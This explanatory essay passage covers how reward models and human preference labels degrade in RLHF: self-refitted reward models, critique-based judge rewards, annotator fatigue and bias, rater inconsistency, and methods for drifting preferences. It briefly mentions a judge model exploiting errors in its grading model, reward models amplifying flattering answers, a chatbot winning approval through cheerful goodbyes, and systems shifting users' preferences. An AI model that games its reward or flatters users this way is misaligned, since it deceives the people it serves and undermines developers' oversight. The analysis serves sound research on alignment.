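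Huang and colleagues compared R2M with the same reinforcement learning algorithm using a fixed reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 28.4% to 34.5%. On summarization, a smaller model improved from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the chat result to 25.4%, below the fixed reward model's 28.4%, which is good evidence that the hidden states carried useful information. Refitting only the scoring layer on self-generated labels gave 31.0% on chat but 66.9% on summarization, worse than the fixed reward model.

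R2M also improved the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. Because that test uses a fixed set of answers, it shows that the reward model improved in general, but not whether it stayed accurate on the outputs of the policy it was training.

The self-generated labels can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. If the model wrongly scores a flattering answer highest, the next refit will label that answer as preferred and widen its lead. The hidden states may help the model detect a change in the policy, but no person checks whether the change is bad. Huang and colleagues report that R2M moved the policy further from its starting point than the fixed reward did, so such an error could grow larger.

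The main experiments did not compare R2M or the reweighting method with a reward model refitted on fresh human labels of the current policy's outputs. Huang and colleagues did train one fixed reward model further on UltraFeedback's labels, and R2M beat it by 4 points on chat. But those labels were for existing answers rather than the current policy's outputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit of fresh labels either method can recover.

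### Old human critiques, new outputs

Some human judgments can be applied to outputs that the annotators never saw. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an AI judge that reads two answers, writes a critique and names the better one. The judge is the policy, and its critiques are the outputs that change during training. Rewarding the judge only for choosing correctly is risky because it can guess right for bad reasons. The researchers found bad reasons behind 26% of the correct choices by one leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 44% of those by a much smaller model.

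For part of the data, people had written their own critiques. If a person noted that answer B contained a historical error, that remark can be used to check any critique the judge later writes about the same pair. Another language model measures the overlap between the main points of the two critiques. The judge then earns

- 0 if it chooses the wrong answer,
- 1 if it chooses the right answer with a poor critique,
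- 1 + λ′ if it chooses the right answer and its critique matches the person's,

where λ′ is a bonus between 0 and 1. An output in an invalid format costs it a point.

Most pairs have no human critique, so a second model, MetaRM, learns to predict their rewards by minimizing squared error. In the online version, each training step begins by refitting MetaRM on the judge's newest critiques of the pairs that people critiqued. MetaRM then scores the rest. Each step therefore produces new labels for new outputs while the human text stays the same.

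Offline MetaRM, fitted only at the start, became steadily less accurate during training, while online MetaRM stayed accurate. Wang and colleagues show this in charts but give no numbers. They also report that online MetaRM did about as well as having human critiques for every pair, though not necessarily on unfamiliar kinds of data. The whole scheme made each training step 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.

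The critique reward improved the finished judge modestly. Without it, the smaller judge averaged 61.6% across seven benchmarks. Wang and colleagues give 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores they list average only 63.4%, so the gain is about 2 points rather than 3. That gain is for the critique reward as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the online refits contributed.

The method depends on the automatic comparison between critiques. Wang and colleagues checked it against 49 hand-labeled examples, and the model they chose for training got 42 right. A judge under training could learn to exploit such a model's errors. Still, a written reason is more reusable than a choice between A and B. A developer who expects the policy to change a lot could ask raters for reasons from the start, even if that means collecting fewer judgments.

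### Which part needs people again

The reweighting formula makes the limit of old labels unusually clear. In full, the weight for moving from the old situation to the new one is

w = [π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x) / (π₀(y⁺ | x) π₀(y⁻ | x))] × [P_now(y⁺ over y⁻) / P_then(y⁺ over y⁻)].

The first bracket describes how the policy has changed, which the developer can compute. The second describes how people's choices have changed. Ackermann and colleagues assume that people would choose as before, so the second bracket equals 1 and can be omitted.

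In the earlier example, raters chose A over B 73% of the time in January and 62% in June. To match June's preferences, each January vote for A should count 0.62/0.73, or 0.85 times as much, and each vote for B 0.38/0.27, or 1.41 times as much. Nobody can calculate these weights from January's data or the policy's hidden states, so someone has to ask people in June.

A developer can prepare for such a change without knowing its direction. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) train the policy for the worst case among all populations whose preference data would lie within a chosen distance of the original data. This may limit the damage when a model's users differ from its raters. But the resulting policy will fit each of these populations less well than a policy trained on that population's current judgments, and the method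 doesn't protect against shifts larger than the chosen distance.

New human labels are also needed when the policy produces outputs with no close match in the old comparisons, even if people's values haven't changed. For example, when an assistant starts writing whole programs instead of short functions, raters face questions that earlier raters never had to answer. Old labels are most useful when the policy has come to favor outputs that were uncommon in the original data but not absent from it.

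A small amount of new labeling can show why a reward model is failing. Raters rejudge a sample of old pairs and judge a sample of pairs from the current policy, and the developer checks the reward model's predictions against both sets of judgments. Errors mainly on the new pairs suggest that the policy has moved beyond the reward model's range. If the predictions have also become worse on the old pairs, the judgments have changed, and reweighting alone won't fix the reward. With 1,000 judgments in each sample and accuracy around 70%, a difference in accuracy of more than about 4 points between the samples is unlikely to be chance.

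The old and new samples may not be equally difficult. Huang and colleagues observed that a policy's answers to the same prompt become more alike late in training, and similar answers are harder to rank. The developer should therefore have several people judge each pair. If they agree less on the new pairs than on the old ones, some of the reward model's lost accuracy comes from the new pairs being harder to rank, and refitting the model will not recover it.

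## What annotator fatigue does to preference labels

New labels can correct a reward model only if they record what people prefer, and a rater near the end of a long shift may be skimming. Refitting the model on such a rater's labels can add errors, but freezing it keeps any errors the original raters made by skimming.

Fatigue can make a rater's choices more random or bias them in a particular direction. Both kinds of error enter the dataset as ordinary votes for A or B, but bias can do far more damage.

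### Noise and bias

In the earlier pair of outputs with a reward gap of 1, rested raters choose A 73% of the time and tired raters with β = 0.5 choose it 62% of the time. If half the labels come from tired raters, 68% of all labels favor A, and the fitted reward gap is 0.74 instead of 1. At λ = 0.1, a policy that initially gave both outputs equal probability would then favor A by about 1,600 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. Users are unlikely to notice the difference.

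Suppose instead that the tired raters choose as sharply as before but lean towards B by 2.5 points, perhaps because B is longer and looks more thorough at a glance. Their gap is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so they choose A 18% of the time. A's overall share drops to 46%, the fitted gap becomes −0.17, and the policy would favor B by nearly 6 to 1. More labels from the same mix of raters would not correct this gap or the 0.74 in the first case.

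Noise can still reverse a decision when developers add several reward signals together. If a second signal with equal weight, say a brevity score, favors B by 0.8, then A wins by 0.2 when all raters are rested and loses by 0.06 when half are tired. Noise also matters more if it is concentrated in one kind of prompt. If raters always reach the coding prompts last, the fitted gaps shrink only for coding. The same λ then keeps the policy closer to its starting point on coding than on other tasks.

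Labels from tired raters also carry less information, even if the developer knows exactly how tired each rater was. A standard measure of how much one choice reveals about the reward gap is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. In this example, this is 0.197 for a rested rater and 0.059 for a tired one with β = 0.5, so it takes more than three labels from tired raters to replace one from a rested rater.

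### How judgments change over a task

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students, all native speakers of Setswana, as they labeled the sentiment of tweets in seven batches of 500. Agreement between the students, measured by kappa (κ), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, rising consistently for two of the three students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labeling with little thought.

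A change in the mix of tweets can also lengthen runs. If tweets arrive in random order, a careful annotator's average run is 1/(1 − Σp²), where the p's are the shares of each label. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives 1.62. A batch with 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral tweets would give 1.85 with no loss of care. The longer runs are therefore evidence of autopilot only if the mix of tweets stayed roughly constant.

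The fall in agreement also has possible explanations other than fatigue. κ was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within the same minute, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Later batches took longer, with an average spread of over 20 days in the last one, and coincided with tests and end-of-semester deadlines. The students may have been tired or busy, or forgotten how they had been applying the labels. They may also have sometimes worked at the same time, since all three labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other. The software hid their labels from one another, but if they talked about them, the early agreement was too high and part of the later decline was a return to independent judgment.

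Labeling speed did not indicate label quality here. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. A developer who flagged unusually fast work would have checked the wrong labels.

A much larger dataset suggests that severe declines within a short session are rare. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), analyzes CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". Only 18 workers, or 0.7%, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session. A worker with a steady 95% accuracy would drop that much by chance less than once in a thousand sessions, so chance probably explains few of the 18 cases, although less accurate workers vary more.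 Half of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks, so those checks would not have removed them. The count doesn't include smaller declines, and sorting 200 images is much lighter work than reading long answers all day.

Professionals' judgments can change more. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The drop could be noise or bias, because a radiologist who becomes quicker to suspect cancer loses specificity without becoming less consistent.

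None of these people were comparing answers from a language model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, and that most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labeling. It is therefore uncertain how large the effect on preference labels is, and how much of it is noise rather than bias.

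### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that sustained strain biases raters toward replies that immediately validate the user's feelings and leave practical advice for later. The strain could come from the comparisons themselves, if many prompts concern abuse or suicide, or from moderation work that the same contractors do on other days. They present no data that test this hypothesis.

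Even a small bias from fatigued raters could matter. If a share f of the labels come from fatigued raters, and fatigue raises their chance of choosing the validating reply by δ, the pooled probability of choosing that reply rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, a reward gap of 0.12. At λ = 0.1, the policy would favor the validating reply by about 3.3 to 1. The values of f and δ are illustrative, not estimates of the actual bias.

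Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material may also err together. If raters work in groups of n and ρ is the correlation between judgments within a group, the number of independent observations shrinks by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the shift fδ but makes it harder to detect. The standard error of an even split rises from 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent judgments to 7.2 with 48, which is more than twice the 3-point shift in the example. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

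Agreement checks are poor at catching a shared bias because they measure whether raters choose alike, whatever the reason. In the earlier example, two rested raters who each choose A 73% of the time agree with each other 61% of the time. Two tired raters with β = 0.5 agree only 53% of the time, so the check might catch the noise. Two tired raters who both lean towards the longer answer agree 70% of the time, the highest score of the three pairs.

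Measuring agreement between raters can reveal a bias if only some of them share it. In a pool with equal numbers of rested and biased raters, average agreement drops to 50%, and comparing the two groups would show that they favor different outputs. The check fails when everyone works under the same conditions. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the same raters also fails then, because a model that has learned their bias will predict their choices better.

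To test the hypothesis directly, a company would examine whether a rater's preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing material. This requires records that outsiders rarely have. The other four predictions concern finished models:

- The validating style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on distressing prompts.
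- On those prompts, affected models should spend more of each reply on validation relative to advice.
- On borderline safety prompts, they should offer emotional support more often than a stock refusal.

The proposed audit would collect at least five replies to each of 200 prompts and score them with automated measures of validation, advice and refusal. The planned pilot would apply the audit to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model. Even a clear pattern would reveal little about annotator fatigue, because GPT-4o, rather than human raters, judged the new comparisons in Tulu 3's preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that the pilot can only test the audit itself. A pattern could also appear because a company made its model warmer on purpose.

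A company with timestamped labels could use them to test the fatigue hypothesis. If annotators' choices stay stable during a session, after the company controls for prompt topics, model versions and changes in the instructions, the hypothesis becomes much less plausible.

### Inconsistent raters may not be tired

Developers often respond to unreliable labels by dropping the least reliable raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine what this does to judgments of harm. They use PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculate

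inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of an equal number of that rater's scores drawn at random.

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and a rater's inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm score. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared opinion, removing inconsistent raters would not raise the average harm score so much.

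The 18.6% figure should be treated with some caution. The paper's discussion describes the filter as "removing only the most inconsistent annotators", but the method in its appendix removes the less consistent half of the pool. The simulation repeatedly draws five annotators per prompt and counts the prompt as harmful if most of them score it above 50. Compared with the full pool, using only the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Repeating the simulation with randomly chosen halves would show how many reversals come simply from using fewer annotators.

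This measure of inconsistency doesn't account for time, so it can't detect fatigue. It can also penalize careful work. Suppose five privacy prompts range from a harmless question to a plan for stalking someone. A rater who reads the prompts and scores them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 has a high variance within the theme, which counts as inconsistency. Another rater who scores by keyword, giving 90 to anything that mentions personal data, has no variance within the theme and counts as perfectly consistent.

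The same effect may account for part of the link between consistency and strictness. People who consider almost every prompt in a dangerous theme very harmful give scores near 100, which leaves little room for variation. More permissive people reserve the highest scores for the worst cases and use more of the scale. Filtering raters by this measure would then remove many permissive raters because of their opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. But a filter can remove people who share a minority opinion even if it leaves the demographic mix unchanged.

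Showing someone the same item again gives cleaner evidence. In another dataset, PRISM, one participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real opinion, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or a similar formality. The differences in those 25 cases need not be due to fatigue.

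Timing can distinguish fatigue from the lack of an opinion. Raters who lack an opinion should answer repeated questions inconsistently from the start of the session, while tiring raters should become less consistent as they work. A developer who sees the first pattern should keep the rater and either drop the question or add an "unsure" button.

### Limiting sessions and shuffling the work

The obvious remedy is to have people stop working before they tire, but the evidence for any particular limit is indirect. Mou and colleagues draw on a study that compared trainees' first drafts of 117,402 radiology reports with the final versions. The drafts became less similar to the final versions as the day went on, but similarity recovered somewhat around midday, perhaps because of a lunch break.

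Workers tire at different rates. One CIFAR-10H worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate, so a limit of 100 images would have worked well. Another worker's accuracy collapsed between roughly the 100th and 120th images but then recovered completely, and the same limit would have discarded 80 mostly good answers. Shorter sessions also spread a project over more days. In the Setswana data, labels given more than a day apart agreed least, so a developer who limits sessions might want all the raters to label each batch on the same days.

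Randomizing the order of prompts spreads fatigue evenly across tasks, so it doesn't weaken the reward for one type of task in particular. Randomizing which output appears on the left is more useful because it can turn a bias into noise. Suppose half the labels come from tired raters who always click the left-hand output. If output A is always on the right, A's share of the labels falls from 73% to 37%, and the preference reverses. If A appears on each side equally often, its share is 62%. The fitted gap is 0.47, which is too small but has the right sign.

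Shuffling won't help with a lean towards longer answers, because B is the longer answer on either side of the screen.

### Hidden repeats and pay

Another option is to slip earlier comparisons back into a rater's work without announcing it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. (Anchor comparisons apply the same idea to changes over months.)

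The timing of the repeats determines what they can detect. The figures below use the earlier example with a true gap of 1 and assume each person's choices vary as much as the model predicts.

| When the rater sees the pair | Rater does not tire | Rater's β falls to 0.5 | Rater starts to favor the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice while rested | 61% agreement | 61% | 61% |
| Once rested, once tired | 61% | 56% | 35% |
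| Twice while tired | 61% | 53% | 70% |

If the same pair is shown twice in quick succession near the end of a session, a rater who has become biased would look highly consistent. Showing the pair once near the beginning and again near the end exposes the bias, and the direction in which raters switch shows what they have started to favor.

Twenty repeats are too few to judge one person on pairs like these. The standard error is about 11 percentage points, larger than the 8-point difference between a rested rater and one with β = 0.5. Fatigue is easier to detect on pairs with a clearer winner. If the true reward gap is 3, a rested rater agrees with their own earlier choice 91% of the time, while one whose β has halved does so 70% of the time. Developers can also combine the repeats from 100 raters to estimate precisely how much the whole group tires, but this doesn't identify which raters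 are tired.

Some developers may want to tie pay to these checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that comparing annotators with an expert works poorly for preferences, because the two may honestly disagree. They propose judging annotators on self-consistency instead, and compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality.

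The developer can never observe quality perfectly, so it does worse than it would under an ideal contract. When it checks n labels, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the threshold bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. Checking four times as many labels would therefore cut the gap to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half under the bonus. No contract in this model shrinks the gap at a faster rate than 1/n.

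These results assume that a careless annotator chooses at random. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion as a cause of poor labels, and their model covers it when the result is noise. But an annotator who always chose the longer answer would be consistent with almost no effort, and could collect the full reward for consistency on every batch. Paying for agreement with the majority would be worse, because it would also punish honest dissenters. The developer would do better to include some pairs where the longer answer is plainly wrong. Pay can motivate a bored rater but doesn't relieve exhaustion, and an exhausted rater may even work longer to earn the bonus.

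### Letting reliability vary over time

If a developer can't prevent fatigue, the reward model could account for it. Mou and colleagues tested a related idea in a system that sends each image either to a classifier or to a human expert. They simulated the experts, basing their accuracy on the records of three CIFAR-10H workers. When the system could take time into account, its accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.8% with the worker who deteriorated after 120 images, and by 2.2 and 0.9 points with the other two. Most of the gain came from learning when each worker's accuracy tended to drop. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

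These are favorable conditions. Mou and colleagues picked the three workers with the steepest declines out of the 18, and in the main test each simulated expert followed the same pattern during training and testing. The system can also learn when an expert is wrong because the images have correct answers, which preferences don't have in the same way.

A preference model would need to estimate the change from the choices themselves. One way is to give rater n at time t their own choice sharpness and their own lean towards length:

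P(A over B) = σ(βₙₜ(r(A) − r(B)) + bₙₜ(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))),

where ℓ is the length of an output and b measures how strongly the tired rater is drawn to it. If the developer knew that β had fallen to 0.5, the tired raters' 62% would correctly imply a gap of 1. If the developer knew that the second term was −2.5, their 18% would imply the same gap. Few raters supply enough labels to estimate both quantities hour by hour, so the model would have to borrow information from other raters.

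It would also need a moment at which β = 1 and b = 0, since otherwise a taste for long answers could be either fatigue or a real preference. The start of the session would be a poor standard for the rest of the day if the rater were still learning the instructions in the first half hour. The third CIFAR-10H worker, for example, became more accurate over the first few images.

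## Whether a shift in feedback comes from the public, the raters or the system itself

A developer can usually assume that a rater's values stay the same during a single session while their attention fades. That assumption doesn't hold over six months, because the raters, the public and the system's outputs can all change.

### One rise in approval, three explanations

Consider an assistant whose users approved of 60% of its replies in January and 70% in June. The approval rate is a sum over groups of users g and types of reply k:

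approval = Σ m(g, k) · p(g, k),

where m is the share of ratings that come from group g judging type k, and p is the chance that this group approves of that type. At least three histories fit both figures.

- New users arrive. Newcomers approve of 80% of replies and long-standing users of 50%, and the newcomers' share of ratings grows from one third to two thirds.
- Everyone becomes more lenient. The same people rate the same types of reply, but each chance of approval rises by 10 percentage points.
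- The policy changes. Users approve of 80% of short replies and 50% of long ones, and the share of short replies grows from one third to two thirds.

A developer who has only the totals can't tell which of these explanations is correct, no matter how many ratings arrive, and each requires a different response. If newcomers have arrived, the developer has to decide how much their ratings should count. If raters have become more lenient, the reward doesn't need to change. If the policy is just writing more of what users already liked, the old reward model may still be accurate.

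Recording the types of user and reply would separate changes in m from changes in p, but it wouldn't explain why p changed. The same kind of user may approve of the same kind of reply more often because their values have changed, because they have lowered their standards, or because months of using the assistant have made them more favorable to it.

Simple leniency doesn't affect comparisons, because a rater who becomes more generous to every reply still ranks them in the same order. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for training agents from live scores, compares only scores from the same short window and treats gaps below 5% of the scoring range as no preference. If each score is the true quality plus the rater's current leniency, subtracting one score from another given moments later cancels the leniency. But a rater who gradually comes to favor long answers will favor them within every window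 too, so the method can't remove that kind of drift.

Response times may help identify the source of a shift. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, in its model, some reward parameters can be recovered from choices and response times together but not from choices alone. This is plausible because people tend to hesitate when two options are close. But fatigue and practice also change how fast people work, so a developer would need a link between response time and preference that holds for both tired and practiced raters.

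### Anchor comparisons with two panels

A more direct approach is to keep the outputs the same and vary the raters. For example, raters judge a set of anchor pairs in January and choose output A 70% of the time. In June, the developer shows the same pairs, with the same instructions, to one panel of returning January raters and another of new recruits from the same population.

| Returning raters choose A | Fresh recruits choose A | First explanation to check |
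|---|---|---|
| 60%, down from 70% | 70% | The raters have drifted |
| 60%, down from 70% | 60% | Public values or the instructions have changed |
| 70% | 70%, while live approval climbs | The policy's outputs have changed |
| 70% | 60% | The public has changed but the old raters keep to January's standard, or the recruits come from a different population |

If both panels choose A less often, the developer can give half the fresh recruits January's instructions and half June's. If only those with June's instructions choose A less often, the new wording caused the drop. If both halves do, a change in values becomes more likely.

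If anchor ratings stay steady while live approval rises, the panels can compare the policy's January outputs with its June outputs. A clear preference for the June outputs suggests the policy has improved. If the panels see no improvement, the policy may be gaining approval in some other way, as Meta's chatbot did with its cheerful goodbyes. The mix of users may also have changed, which the panels could miss because their members are not the people who rate live replies.

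The panels need to be fairly large. With 400 independent judgments in each, the difference between 60% and 70% has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 in each, the standard error is 6.7 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The returning panel has two weaknesses. The raters who stay for six months may differ from those who quit, so the developer should compare each rater's later choices with their own January choices. Repeating the questions may also change the answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that asking people for a preference helps to form it. After choosing, people often value the chosen option more, especially if their initial preference was weak. Raters who judge the same pair every month may therefore become attached to their first answer. Fresh recruits avoid this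 problem because they see each pair only once, but their answers are comparable across months only if the developer recruits them in the same way each time.

Neither panel is enough to tell whether the system itself has changed people's preferences, since fresh recruits may use the assistant at home. Testing for this requires a group with no exposure to the assistant. If the share with a given preference falls from 70% to 60% among exposed recruits and from 70% to 67% among unexposed recruits, 3 points of the fall are common to both groups and the other 7 are associated with exposure.

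People who avoid an assistant may differ from its users in many ways, so a randomized comparison is better. The developer could withhold a new version from a random tenth of users for three months, then show both groups the anchors. This would measure the new version's influence, but not that of the whole product. When an assistant is popular enough, even people who have never opened it read text it wrote and talk to its users, so the comparison will probably understate its influence.

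### What repeated questions have found

Checks of this kind are standard advice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to guard against annotator drift. OpenAI used a simple version in an early project on summarizing Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers were worried about "labeler drift", so in most batches they included comparisons between summaries people had written and summaries from a baseline model trained to imitate them. The rate at which labelers preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant, within noise.

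This is reassuring about large shifts, but it is a weaker test than the two-panel design. The researchers repeated a type of comparison instead of showing the same pairs again. They also trained several successive baselines over the project, so a better baseline could offset a stricter standard. Because they measured one rate for the whole workforce, opposite changes among new and experienced labelers could cancel out. They give no figures for the rate. If two batches each contained 200 of these comparisons, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 5 points, and a drift of 3 or 4 points would be hard to distinguish from noise.

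A much smaller study illustrates how such cancellation can happen. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the repeated items the same label 76% of the time, and the other did so 84% of the time.

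In a later set of examples, the first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, while the second's fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The average of the two rates rose by only 1.6 points. Part of each change may be chance because the examples were different, but the first annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. The researchers had shuffled papers from 2019 and 2026 together, so drift affected judgments of both years and distorted the comparison between them less than it distorted the rate for either year. A developer can limit the effect of drift in the same way by mixing old and new outputs within each session.

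Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, provide much more data, from judgments about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the 60 choices in each session were the same every time, and each appeared twice per session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

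Values have little time to change in two weeks, so much of this instability is probably noise. A company that repeats a question six months later should expect some reversals even if nobody has changed their mind. It can estimate that noise by showing each question twice within a session, and only instability beyond that estimate suggests a lasting change.

The order of the answers matters too. Keswani and colleagues measure stability as the share of a person's answers that match their most common one, which ignores order. Someone who chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times scores 0.5, as does someone who alternates between them over ten answers, though the first pattern looks like a change of mind and the second like indecision.

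They also fitted a separate model of each person's choices in each session. The predictions of these models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Noise of constant strength would not produce this pattern, so something was changing gradually. Some participants came to rely on fewer patient characteristics, but this doesn't show why. Someone who decided, on reflection, that alcohol use should not count could make the same choices as someone who got bored and stopped reading that line.

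### Giving old comparisons less weight

Many algorithms for changing preferences avoid asking why the labels moved and simply favor recent ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version, Non-Stationary DPO, lets the reward depend on time:

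P(A over B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t)).

The goal is to learn the reward at the present time, T, from comparisons that people made earlier. Training therefore minimizes

− Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(r(y⁺, T) − r(y⁻, T)),

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. As in ordinary DPO, the policy's own probabilities stand in for r. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1, those from one period earlier a weight of γ, and so on.

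With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 periods. Over a long history, the total weight is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20,

the same as 20 periods' data at full weight. A sliding window is cruder, since it keeps the last w periods at full weight and drops everything older.

The method doesn't assume any particular pattern of drift, but its theory requires a limit B on how far the reward parameters move in total. For d parameters and T periods, Son and colleagues set γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), so faster drift requires faster forgetting. Forgetting reduces accuracy. For a given total drift, their bound on the policy's lost reward shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while comparable methods for unchanging preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

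A synthetic experiment compared ordinary DPO, DPO with a sliding window, and Non-Stationary DPO, which discounts older comparisons. It used 20 comparisons in each of 100 periods. The true preferences stayed fixed for 33 periods, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed at their new values. Ordinary DPO predicted the final preferences worst. Non-Stationary DPO and the sliding window reached similar accuracy, but Non-Stationary DPO needed fewer training steps. The best window was 33 periods, almost exactly the length of the final stable stretch, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Non-Stationary DPO's final accuracy was stable for discounts between 0.5 and 0.9.

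Son and colleagues then trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on three datasets with simulated drift, but did not test the sliding window on them.

In the first dataset, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-Stationary DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt did not help much.

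In the second, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain period, and a different one supplied them afterward. In the third, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. The discounted method's advantage reached 20 points when the change was late and affected most pairs. With no drift, the method matched ordinary DPO.

Ordinary DPO handles a late change badly because it gives every comparison equal weight. If every preference reverses for the last 20 of 100 periods, 80% of the comparisons still support the old order, so ordinary DPO learns it. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 periods carry about 65% of the weight, enough to shift the model towards the new order.

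In the third dataset, however, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which developers rarely know in practice. The formula gives 0.91 for a change at period 51 and 0.76 for one at period 81.

In the simulations, whenever the feedback drifted, the preferences the model was supposed to learn drifted too. If the raters drift but those preferences don't, the same discount does harm. For example, raters might choose A from a pair 70% of the time for 80 periods and 60% of the time for the last 20.

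| Method | Estimated share for A | Error if the public changed (correct share 60%) | Error if only the raters drifted (correct share 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68% | 8 points too high | 2 points too low |
| Discount of 0.95 | 63.5% | 3.5 points too high | 6.5 points too low |
| Sliding window of 20 periods | 60% | None | 10 points too low |

A method that tracks value change better also absorbs rater drift faster. No choice of γ avoids this, because value change and rater drift can produce the same labels. The sliding-window jury in Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment has the same weakness if its new jurors share a bias.

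Anchors can supply the missing information. If the rate among fresh recruits has also fallen to 60%, a strong discount on the old comparisons is reasonable. If only the returning raters have changed, the developer should keep the old comparisons at full weight and correct or replace the new ones. A fall from 70% to 60% is a shift of 0.44 in log-odds, which a developer could add back when fitting the returning raters' recent choices, but only for outputs that differ in the same way as the anchor pairs do.

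Later work makes updating more selective without solving this problem. *PEARL* (2026) adapts to prediction errors so that it can forget selectively when only some users' preferences have changed. In one simulation, three-quarters of users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds of training and then held steady. PEARL fell behind a simpler "greedy" method at first, overtook it in the fourth round and was 3.6 points ahead after ten. Selective forgetting would preserve what the system had learned about users who hadn't changed. But a user who starts rating carelessly also becomes harder to predict, so PEARL could mistake carelessness for a change in preferences. The simulation didn't test this because it included no users who became careless.

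*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* makes the strongest formal case for continual updating. The 2026 paper proves that if a user's preference can switch at an unknown time, an agent that never learns from feedback after acting makes mistakes in proportion to the number of rounds. With two actions and a switch equally likely in any of 100 rounds, the best fixed plan makes about 25 mistakes on average. An agent that updates after its first error makes about one mistake per switch. The proof assumes that feedback after an error reveals the right action, but feedback from someone who has drifted, or whom the agent has persuaded, may not.

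### When the system changes the preferences it learns from

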